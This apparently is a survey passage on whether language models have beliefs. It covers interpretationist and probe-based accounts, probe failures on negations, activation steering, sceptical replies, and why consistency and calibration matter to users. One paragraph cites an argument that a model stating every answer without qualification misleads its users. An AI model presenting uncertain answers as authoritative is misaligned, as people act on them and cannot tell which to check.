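*Interpretationists* hold that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it does. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) points out that this doesn't require consciousness, so even very simple creatures could have beliefs. It applies the view to models' use of new names to refer to new things, which is easier to explain if models have intentions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether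 the beliefs that researchers elicit from a model predict its decisions. It finds that describing models as having beliefs can be useful, but accepts that a sceptic could agree with every result and still deny that models believe anything.

Those who take a *representational* approach look for beliefs inside the model. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes conditions that an internal state should meet to count as belief-like. As Millière and Buckner summarise them, the states should track the truth, be consistent with one another, guide what the model writes, and be readable by the same method across different subjects. Researchers often look for such states with a *probe*, a small program trained to tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement is true. In one test by Levinstein and Herrmann, probes did worse than chance on negations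 of the statements they were trained on. The probes had apparently learned to detect something that usually accompanies truth in simple sentences.

Later results are more encouraging. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, found that they could reliably change what models did by adjusting the activity their probes had identified, though the states were only moderately coherent. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that such methods are still too fragile and that behaviour should come first. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that models meet the main conditions for representing the world, but that the evidence doesn't settle whether they have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires also require.

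Sceptics think it is a category mistake to talk about a model's beliefs, like asking what a library thinks, though some accept it as a convenient fiction. Sceptics can point out that a model's answers change easily with the prompt, which would be odd if it had settled opinions.

If having beliefs requires some degree of consistency, a model that constantly contradicts itself on a subject has no beliefs about it, rather than irrational ones. Contradictions are therefore better evidence of irrationality when they are occasional lapses in a mostly consistent model.

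Users don't have to settle whether a model has beliefs before expecting its answers to be consistent and calibrated, because people act on those answers. A railway timetable has no beliefs, but if one page lists the last train at 10:15 and another lists it at 10:45, someone may be stranded. The timetable is defective, though not irrational, and the railway should correct it. A weather app doesn't need beliefs either, but its forecasts are more useful if they are calibrated.

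How a model expresses confidence matters for the same reason. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that when a model states everything without qualification, its users learn to treat all its answers as equally authoritative. They then can't tell which ones to check.

This defence doesn't justify demanding consistency from a base model whose only task is to imitate people who disagree, or saying that a model lacks the concept of being in front of something because it fails the questions about queues. But a user who needs to put 1,000 people in order can still learn from the test that GPT-5.4 should reason before answering.
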